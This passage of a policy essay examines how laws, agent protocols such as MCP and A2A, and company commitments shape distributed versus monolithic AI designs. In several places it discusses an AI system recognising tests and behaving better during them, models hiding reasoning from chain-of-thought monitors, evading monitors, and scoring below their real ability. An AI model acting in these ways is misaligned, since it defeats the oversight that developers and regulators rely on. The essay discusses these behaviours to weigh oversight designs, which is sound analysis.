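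Compliance costs also affect who can stay in the market. The same $5.2 million is about 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 26% for one that earns $20 million. Small developers might sell out to larger ones or rent models from them. A threshold could therefore encourage more models while the fixed costs reduce the number of owners. The result would be the router from the earlier examples, in which one company owns many specialist models.

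Lawmakers have tried to spare smaller firms. California does so directly with a $500 million revenue test. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, extends some of the Act's concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. The Act also exempts providers of free, open-source models from some paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk.

The EU threshold is also becoming a poorer way to identify the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected dozens of models to exceed it within months and reported in April that the Commission had not committed to changing it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to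 10²⁶ and an estimate that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. At 10²⁶, the company in the example could train its single large model without any systemic-risk duties and would have no legal reason to split it.

### The 90% cut in car exhaust

A compute threshold affects design by accident. The US Clean Air Act of 1970, by contrast, was meant to change cars, but Congress specified only the result and left manufacturers to choose how to achieve it. By the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed, and by 1976 they had to emit 90% less nitrogen oxide than 1971 cars did. No manufacturer could mass-produce such a car when the Act passed.

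The Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant one extra year if manufacturers had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. They applied in 1972, and the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused. In February 1973 a federal appeals court told him to reconsider, partly because refusing would cause economic damage if he was wrong about the technology. He then granted the year but set interim limits for 1975, with stricter ones in California.

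The interim limits were still tight enough to change most cars. To meet them, manufacturers fitted most new American cars in 1975 with catalytic converters, which turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in the exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the EPA required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974. Congress postponed the full limits again in 1974 and 1977. The hydrocarbon limit applied to 1980 cars and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 cars, five and six years late, and Congress weakened the nitrogen oxide limit.

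Honda met the original 1975 limits for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons without a catalytic converter, by redesigning the engine to burn fuel more completely. Most of its rivals preferred a device they could attach to the engines they already made. AI companies might respond to an outcome rule as those rivals did, by adding a monitor to their existing monolithic model. If the monitor worked, the rule would give them no reason to divide the model.

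The same Act later acquired something close to a design rule. From 1971, new coal-fired power stations had to keep sulphur dioxide below a fixed limit, which they could do by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. In 1977 Congress also required them to remove a percentage of the sulphur, whatever coal they burned, which in practice forced them to install scrubbers to clean the smoke. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal supported the change because it removed western coal's advantage. When Congress capped total emissions in 1990 and let power companies trade permits, many older stations switched to low-sulphur coal because it was cheaper than scrubbing. A design rule for AI would give companies a similar reason to lobby for whichever architecture they already sell.

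### An outcome rule that could favour distributed AI

Nobody can measure an AI catastrophe in advance the way an inspector can measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory. An outcome rule for AI would therefore have to test something that comes before a catastrophe, such as how quickly people notice a fault or stop the system.

For example, a rule could require a company's staff to find, within a day, at least 18 of 20 alterations that inspectors had secretly made to its system. One alteration might make the system copy customer records to an outside address. In a distributed system, staff could look for unusual messages between agents. In a monolithic one, they might have to rely on the model's explanations or on tools for examining its internal activity. The EU already has some of the powers it would need to enforce such a rule. Its procedural rules, published on EUR-Lex, let the Commission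 demand access to inspect and modify a model's state while using it, up to the level the provider's own employees have.

If passing the test costs $3 million for a monolithic system and $1 million for a distributed one, and the distributed one costs $1.5 million more to run, the distributed system is $0.5 million cheaper and companies have a reason to build it. If passing costs $3 million for both, the monolithic system is $1.5 million cheaper and the rule gives companies no reason to choose a distributed design. If faults are harder to find among many agents, as the tests by Srinivasan and colleagues suggest they can be, the rule would push companies towards single models. A government that wanted safety would accept any of these results, but one that wanted distributed designs for their own sake would accept only the first.

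Small differences in a rule's wording could reverse its effect on design. A rule requiring that a system can be stopped might well favour monolithic designs, since a job spread across several companies' agents is harder to stop. Distributed systems would do better if the rule also required the unaffected parts to keep working, because the operator could shut down one faulty agent and leave the rest running.

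Companies can also design a product to pass a test without reducing the danger the test is meant to measure. In 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI system might similarly recognise a test and behave more safely during it, which is another reason to use the hidden tests discussed earlier.

### Lighter duties, liability and caps

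Lawmakers could openly favour distributed designs by giving them lighter duties. A company might skip part of the systemic-risk assessment if each agent stayed below a capability ceiling and separate firms controlled the agents. The EU would have to change its approach to do this. The European Commission does not accept safeguards around a model as grounds for a provider's claim that the model poses no systemic risk, because the risk still needs continuous assessment. An exemption would also reward companies before anyone had shown that their designs were safer. It would be easier to defend if it covered only duties that the design made unnecessary and the company still had to test the whole system.

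Liability rules would leave the choice of design to companies but make them pay for the harm it causes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them. That largely solves the problem of finding a responsible party, but it could discourage distributed designs. If five suppliers cause €10 million of damage and four cannot pay, the fifth may have to cover all of it. Large companies might therefore refuse to connect their agents to those of uninsured small companies.

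The directive may also favor designs that are easy to inspect. A court can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but the product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove. A company with clear logs of what each agent did would find it easier to rebut the presumption, and an insurer might charge it less. If having many agents made the cause of the harm harder to trace, the presumption would put the distributed design at a disadvantage.

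A cap on each component's capability is the most direct option, and companies could not satisfy it by adding a monitor. The cap would have to be set on measured capability, because a cap on training compute would weaken every year. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year (an assumed rate), then after two years a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations can do what once took 3.6 × 10²⁵. Each of the ten specialists could by then be nearly as capable as the single large model the company avoided building. A cap on capability would last longer, but it would also forbid a strong model that its developer had made safe in some other way. That is a serious drawback, because there is little evidence that divided systems are safer.

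### Should the law take sides?

A common objection to all three options is that the law should be neutral between technologies. Lawmakers usually know less than engineers about which design will work, and their choice can outlast the reasons for it, as happened when Europe reserved radio frequencies for GSM. An industry can also sway the choice in its own favor, as with the scrubber rule. Neutral rules let companies look for cheaper solutions, such as Honda's engine.

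*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) supports a version of this view. It concludes that a provider's first task under EU law is to list everything its agent can do in the outside world, and that this matters more than classifying the agent's architecture. A rule about those actions would apply equally whether a system used one model or ten. The narrow rule suggested earlier, which forbids any agent from both reading private data and sending it outside, would be less neutral between designs, but it targets a specific danger and still allows many of them.

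The 10²⁵-operation threshold does not refer to architecture, but it treats one model and ten specialists differently even when they use the same total compute. Lawmakers could correct this by adding up the compute of all the models in a product. The ten specialists would then count as 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the company would have to assess them together.

Adding up compute would create a different bias, though. If a small firm's product chose among three outside models, each trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, its total would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ and the firm would take on systemic-risk duties, even if the three models together could do little more than one. Testing what the combined product can do would be fairer to both companies. Testing would cost more than counting operations, so compute could still serve as a first filter, and only products above the threshold would need the test.

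## Protocols for connecting AI agents

Developers need a way to connect separate models, and AI companies have largely agreed on two protocols. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, in November 2024. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent find another and give it work, in April 2025. Companies adopted both without being legally required to, so protocols might seem the easiest way to bring about distributed designs.

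### One order through both protocols

Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, describe a restaurant whose manager agent has to order an ingredient urgently. Suppose the ingredient is tomatoes. The manager agent first checks the stock through MCP:

1. The restaurant's stock database sits behind an MCP server, a program that publishes a list of tools and the inputs each one needs. The manager agent's software contains an MCP client, which fetches the list and shows it to the model.
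2. The model picks the stock-checking tool and enters "tomatoes".
3. The client sends the server a request containing the tool's name, the input and some details about the client itself.
4. The server looks up the answer, 2 kilograms, and the client passes it to the model.

*The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes the current version of MCP, in which every request carries everything the server needs to handle it. A busy company can therefore send each request to whichever of its machines is free. When a tool needs something from a person partway through, such as confirmation of a large purchase, the server replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the request with the answer attached.

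The restaurant needs 10 kilograms, so the manager agent contacts a supplier's agent through A2A:

1. It fetches the supplier's Agent Card, a file that the supplier publishes at a standard web address. The card lists the agent's skills, where to send messages and how a client must prove its identity.
2. It sends a message asking for plum tomatoes by four o'clock.
3. The supplier's agent could answer at once, but this job will take a while, so it opens a task with its own number. The task's status changes from "submitted" to "working".
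4. The supplier has no plum tomatoes left. Its agent changes the status to "input required" and offers cherry tomatoes, which the manager agent accepts.
5. The status changes to "completed", and the supplier's agent returns the order confirmation.

*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists eight task statuses, including one that pauses a task until the client supplies missing credentials. Two other protocols can structure the checkout and carry proof that the restaurant authorised the payment.

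MCP and A2A differ mainly in how much the requester controls. The stock-checking tool performs one defined operation, while the supplier's agent decides how to find tomatoes and may call other tools or agents. Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The restaurant sees the card, the task's progress and the result, but not the supplier's model, memory, tools or plan.

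### How rivals came to share them

MCP saves developers work in the same way as the British banks' common interface. Connecting 10 models to 50 tools could take 500 separate connectors, but with MCP it takes 60 pieces of work, one for each model or tool. *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, uses this idealised calculation to explain why MCP spread so quickly. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* reports that OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, began to support MCP in March 2025 and added it to ChatGPT's developer mode that September.

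In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business joined. Google had already given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A two months later. A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Huawei and Alibaba.

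The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that competitors will stay with a shared protocol only if no single company controls it. The original developers kept some influence after the transfer, however. David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer who helped create MCP, is still one of its lead maintainers. The maintainers now keep any feature for at least 12 months after announcing its retirement, which gives users some protection against sudden changes.

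MCP is very widely used. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. By August 2026, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), though the January figure is not public. @IT's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから* reports that Anthropic's Claude models were making more than 1.2 billion MCP tool calls a month in early 2026.

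More than 150 organisations formally support A2A, and the largest American cloud firms host agents that use it. There is less evidence of actual use. An audit on the website veda.ng counted 14 million downloads of A2A's Python kit in the 30 days to 9 August 2026, compared with 328 million for MCP's. The audit also looked for Agent Cards at the standard address on 28 large companies' websites and found none. Download counts include automated builds, and a search of public websites cannot detect agents inside company networks, so neither result measures total use. Businesses are still at an early stage with groups of agents. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) says that 15% of the 501 American business leaders Deloitte surveyed reported large-scale deployments of coordinated agents.

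### Formal standards and China

MCP is a de facto standard. Like TCP/IP, it spread because it worked and was free, without needing a formal body to adopt it first.

Formal standards bodies have mostly supplied components for agent protocols. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's technical standards, produced the OAuth system that both protocols can use for permissions, and the rule that gives Agent Cards a predictable address. Its WIMSE working group covers how programs prove their identity to one another. The Agent Name Service, which ties an agent's name to its operator's web domain, began in 2025 as a draft submitted to the IETF. But anyone can submit a draft, and It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* points out that drafts have no formal standing. The project has since moved to the Linux Foundation.

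Developers formed a community group on agent protocols in 2025 at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises web technology. Such groups can publish reports, but these are not W3C standards. The joint AI committee of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, defined "AI agent" in a vocabulary standard in 2022, but the definition does not specify how agents exchange messages.

Large Chinese companies have built on the same two protocols, A2A and MCP. Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat, one of the first big apps to connect this way, lets users send messages and start calls through a phone's assistant. In September 2026 OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba launched platforms for business agents within two weeks of one another, and all three use MCP, according to AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition*. The platforms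 run different models on different chips, and Huawei's doesn't depend on any Western supplier. Chinese developers have also proposed their own protocol, the Agent Network Protocol, which identifies agents through an existing W3C standard.

### NIST's initiative

The US government has left the lead to industry as well. On 17 February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims:

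- to help industry develop standards for agents, and to maintain American leadership in international standards bodies;
- to support open-source protocols that communities of developers write and maintain;
- to advance research on the security and identity of agents.

NIST itself contributes to the first aim through meetings, studies of gaps in existing standards and "voluntary guidelines", according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The National Science Foundation supports the second aim by funding open-source projects.

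Most of what NIST has published since then concerns identity. In a February concept paper, NIST asked how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents, and it received more than 600 responses. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need the same kind of identity system as people and other software. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* summarises the post's practical warnings. If an agent logs in with an employee's password, nobody can be sure later which of them acted. If it asks the employee to approve every step, she may start clicking "yes" without reading. One alternative is to approve a range of actions in advance and stop the agent if it goes outside that range.

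In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that, under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. The system that enforces permissions should be separate from the model that chooses what to attempt, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet every principle, and it plans laboratory demonstrations and a detailed practice guide.

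NIST cannot require companies to use MCP or A2A, keep logs, limit an agent's abilities or install an off switch. None of the initiative's three aims concerns how developers divide a system's capability. Government agencies could bind their suppliers to the identity principles by writing them into contracts. They would also have to check how their staff used the products, because the OSI purchase requirement changed what agencies bought much more than what they used.

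### Do the protocols favour distributed designs?

A2A removes an obstacle to distributed designs, because each company has to adapt its agent only once to work with all the others. A small company can then sell a specialist agent without negotiating a technical link with every customer.

But MCP saves the developer of a monolithic design the same work. In the earlier example, the developer of one strong model can build one MCP client instead of 50 connectors, and the model can use all 50 tools. The restaurant could also manage without a supplier's agent. If ten suppliers published their price lists and order forms as MCP tools, one strong model could check the stock, compare prices and place the order. That design would be a model with tools, which is not distributed under the earlier definition.

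The usage figures suggest that companies have so far used the protocols mostly to give models more tools, but the evidence is not conclusive because the tool behind an MCP server can itself be an agent. Jones and Blount note that a simple A2A skill can appear as an MCP tool. Soria Parra wants MCP to handle jobs that last for weeks or months, which would let a client hand such a job to an agent behind the server. It will therefore become harder to tell from MCP call counts which design people are using.

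Even A2A, which supports separate control of agents, does not limit what any agent can do. The supplier's card might list a single skill, selling vegetables, while its agent runs on one of the strongest models available. The restaurant and the supplier might also rent the same model, and the restaurant could not learn this from A2A alone because the protocol hides which model the other agent uses.

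Axios suggests that putting the two protocols in one foundation could push the industry toward "more modular, model-agnostic AI systems". But a system with a replaceable model can still be monolithic, as with modular weapons. The protocols make a distributed design cheaper to build, but they don't give developers a reason to prefer one.

### When connecting agents becomes too easy

Making agents easier to connect could also increase risk. Tomašev and colleagues call protocols such as MCP and A2A a "critical enabler" of a patchwork AGI, because they let agents find one another's skills and combine them. They think the spread of these protocols may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents themselves.

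Their argument depends on the cost of deploying agents. While that cost is high, companies connect few agents, and general intelligence is less likely to emerge from the network. Companies may also see little benefit at first, since they have to reorganise to make good use of a new technology, as they did with electricity and computers. But if standards cut the cost of connecting agents to almost nothing, the network could grow complex very quickly, before anyone had built the safeguards it needs.

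Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP kits roughly quadrupled during the first seven months of the year. Safeguards appear to lag behind adoption. Only 26% of the leaders in Deloitte's survey thought their companies' risk, security and governance were ready for agents.

The same survey shows that connecting agents is still difficult. Two thirds of the leaders named the cost and complexity of integration as a leading barrier, and 70% named their inability to trust and govern agents. Distrust is therefore slowing the growth of these networks, which gives companies a commercial reason to improve their safeguards. This incentive is a weak protection, because a company may trust its agents long before it has good grounds to.

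Standards can also make oversight easier. The monitored gateways that Tomašev and colleagues want between agents would be hard to build if every pair of agents used its own message format. The July version of MCP puts the name of the requested tool in a header outside the main message, so a company's gateway can block a forbidden tool without opening the rest. Keeping agents incompatible would therefore delay both the patchwork and some of the means of controlling it. The danger is greatest if companies get easy connection by default but have to add the safeguards themselves.

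### The choices that matter for safety

For the most part, this is how the two protocols work at present.

| Choice | What the protocols provide | What companies decide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Standard ways to log in; signatures for A2A cards | Which agents to trust |
| Permissions | MCP credentials that work on only one server; a pause in A2A when credentials are missing | What each agent may read or do |
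| Logging | Task numbers and statuses in A2A | What to record and who may see it |
| Shutdown | A request to cancel an A2A task | How to stop the work, including any part passed to others |

A signature on the supplier's card shows that nobody has altered the card since the supplier signed it, but not that the supplier is honest. The Agent Name Service would add proof that the supplier controls a particular web domain, along with a public record of each registered version of its agent. The restaurant would still have to decide what to let that agent do.

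In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the data company Eon reports that A2A did not carry the identity of the person making a request, or enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. If a new waiter had told the manager agent to order the tomatoes, the supplier could not have learned this from A2A alone. Eon would still choose A2A again.

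MCP prevents some misuse by forbidding servers to pass a client's credentials to other services. CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026) quotes a security executive who compares MCP and A2A to dial tones, because they make a call possible without settling who may make it. Each company would therefore have to use its own gateway to enforce the narrow rule suggested earlier, under which no agent may both read private data and send it outside.

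Logging is becoming less standard in MCP, whose maintainers plan to retire the feature that lets a server send structured log messages to the client and could remove it from July 2027, according to Tamasevicius in *A2A vs. MCP*. Operators can keep logs in other ways, but they need to read them carefully, because in both MCP and A2A a reply marked as a success can contain the report of a failed job. A separate specification called TRACE, which AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others developed, uses hardware attestation to record what software ran, which tools it used and which policies applied. The Linux Foundation (2026) took it over in August, but neither MCP nor A2A depends on it.

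Shutdown is the hardest of the four to arrange across several companies. Suppose the supplier's agent has booked a van through a third company's agent when the restaurant cancels. The restaurant cannot see the booking, so it has to rely on the supplier to cancel it. In a longer chain, if one operator fails to pass on the cancellation, all the agents after it could keep running.

A2A offers a way to make safeguards compulsory. A company can declare on its agent's card that the agent requires an extension (a set of additional rules), which the other agent must then support before any work begins. Developers already use extensions to carry proof of payment authorisation. A similar extension could require every agent to pass on cancellations and report when work has stopped. A government or large buyer could demand such an extension in its contracts without designing a new protocol, but it would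 still need to test whether the agents complied.

The foundation's maintainers could go further and write such rules into the core specifications, but they cannot make operators upgrade. About a month after MCP's July revision, Tamasevicius tested 487 server addresses from a public registry, and only 22 supported the new method for clients to discover a server's capabilities.

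## What AI companies have promised about how they build

AI companies have agreed on how agents should connect, but no leading developer has publicly committed to a distributed design. A company could, for instance, promise to sell its strongest capabilities only through teams of limited agents, some controlled by other firms. The companies have instead promised tests, audits and delays, and have recently begun to discuss limits on how capable a model may become.

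OpenAI's language comes closest to promising distributed designs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned against concentrating advanced AI in a few companies or countries, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026, favours an industry in which many companies can succeed. But the systems in such an industry could still all be monolithic if each company sold one powerful model.

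### Keeping written reasoning readable

The nearest case concerns how a single model reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect people's ability to read that reasoning. About 40 researchers signed the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Today's reasoning models solve hard problems by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reading them back. A model preparing the financial report might write that revenue rose from $50 million to $56 million, divide one figure by the other, and note an increase of 12%. A person or a second model can read these steps and look for mistakes or bad intentions. With latent reasoning, which researchers have tried on a small scale, the model would pass lists of numbers from one step to the next without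 turning them into words.

Keeping reasoning in text is an architectural choice because it determines how the steps of a computation communicate. It could also limit performance. One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most 17.6 bits of information, while a list of 8,000 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 128,000. Much of that extra capacity might be useless, but developers have a reason to try it. Asking companies to keep reasoning in text therefore means asking them to give up possible performance for easier oversight, and advocates of distributed designs ask for much the same.

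*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that readable reasoning could disappear through changes in training as well as architecture. It proposes two measures that a capable language model can grade with little compute. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer. If the model in the example wrote only "I checked the accounts and growth was 12%", the sentence would be legible but cover almost none of the reasoning.

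The researchers' signatures did not bind their employers, and no leading developer appears to have promised since to keep reasoning in text. The newest models still write out their reasoning, but the text has become less informative. OpenAI acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. He still expects independent monitors to catch specific kinds of misconduct if developers make the monitors stronger as the models grow.

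One explanation is that models need to write down their reasoning only when a task is hard enough, and fewer tasks are hard for a stronger model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the 2025 paper. His November 2026 post, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, looks ahead to "a successor to CoT monitors". A company could therefore have kept a promise to keep reasoning in text even as that promise lost some of its value. The same could happen to a promise that agents will exchange readable messages, if each agent does more of its thinking before it writes one.

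### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Companies have made firmer promises on other subjects. Beginning in July 2023, they made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, report their limitations and protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

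OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Apple signed a year after the first companies, which may explain part of its result. The average was a little over half. The top six, each scoring at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

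These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it for security reasons could score zero. The study's main criticism is therefore that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them. Many commitments were also too vague to make clear what a company had to do. A promise to "favour distributed designs" would have both problems. Outsiders would also find it harder to check than a promise to publish a report, because they cannot see how a company divides a system's work.

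### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology leaders signed the next set of promises, which added auditors. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Four of them were among the high scorers on the 2023 commitments.

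The text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, requires four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack or otherwise access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
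4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House and the companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by then.

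Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal duties, but the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. The same power could make a voluntary commitment to a distributed design enforceable. The risk of punishment also gives companies a reason to promise only what they already intend to do, or to word their promises loosely.

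The accord improves on the 2023 commitments because someone other than the company will check whether the controls work. But each company chooses its own auditor, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings. None of them addresses architecture either. The duty to prevent unintended access specifies only an outcome, so a company could meet it by adding a device to the product it already sells, as most carmakers did to meet the exhaust limits.

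### Anthropic's delays

Some companies have made promises without waiting for the government or their rivals. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work during that time.

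Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. But the article gives one reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A company's promise about its system's architecture would likewise be more credible in such a document than in a blog post.

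thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also quotes Amodei on how one company's practice can spread to others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. A distributed design could spread the same way if enough engineers or customers chose an employer or supplier because of it. There is little sign of that so far, and buyers have mostly wanted the most capable model at a given price.

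### A limit measured by perplexity

Altman and Brockman's proposal goes beyond delays. Its two principles are that developers should agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that they should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests, and making monitorability the main condition for passing the first limit.

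Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, so the perplexity is 64^(1/4) = 2.83. On average, the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A model that gives every correct token 50% has a perplexity of 2.

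Developers usually report the natural logarithm, called the loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. OpenAI's real figures cover a similar range. On a set of the company's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

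OpenAI has not committed to a number. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date, and the later proposal does not name anyone to enforce a limit. OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause is some evidence that it would accept a limit. But a shared limit would need its competitors' agreement, and competition law may restrict what they can agree to.

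### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. He regards loss as an excellent research tool, but loss alone as a poor basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and use tools.

Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, which compare loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

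| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity does not capture advances outside pretraining. In the table, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart, which shows how large those advances can be.

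Kaplan also worries that a cap restricting only pretraining would lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He would combine a capability score taken after all training with tests of whether a model can evade its monitors and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

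Companies are also hard to compare because they use different data and different ways of cutting text into tokens, so the same loss can mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared dataset. They are more concerned that a company could make its model score below its real ability, and that researchers would keep finding better training methods. Those unused methods could produce a sudden jump in capability if someone stole them or the companies lifted the cap.

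Larsen and colleagues still support even a simple cap, as long as a reasonable third party applies it, because it would gain time and the companies could improve it later. This is a fair answer to the objection that the cap is incomplete. Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning remains, however, because a cap could make training riskier while slowing progress.

A cap on training compute would not avoid these problems. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic now recommends a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned of a related problem almost two years earlier, when developers were turning from larger training runs to models that reason for longer.

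### Would a cap on each model favour networks?

A cap on perplexity applies to one model at a time, so a company could in principle build a network of models that all stay below it. Developers would probably try easier routes first. In an invented example, the best model under the cap solves 60% of a set of tasks. More reinforcement learning raises this to 75% without changing the perplexity, and 100 copies of the improved model, working together, solve 80%. The network gain is only 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. Like the 100 copies in the earlier examples, this system is still a monolithic design.

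The choice of test data could favour specialists. A model trained mostly on chemistry might predict chemistry papers extremely well but ordinary text or code rather badly. If the companies measured perplexity on general text, the cap would allow this model even if it outperformed every permitted generalist in its field. A company could then build one specialist for each field and add a router. A hard cap would give the company a much stronger reason to pay to train them separately than the $3.2 million saving in the compute example did.

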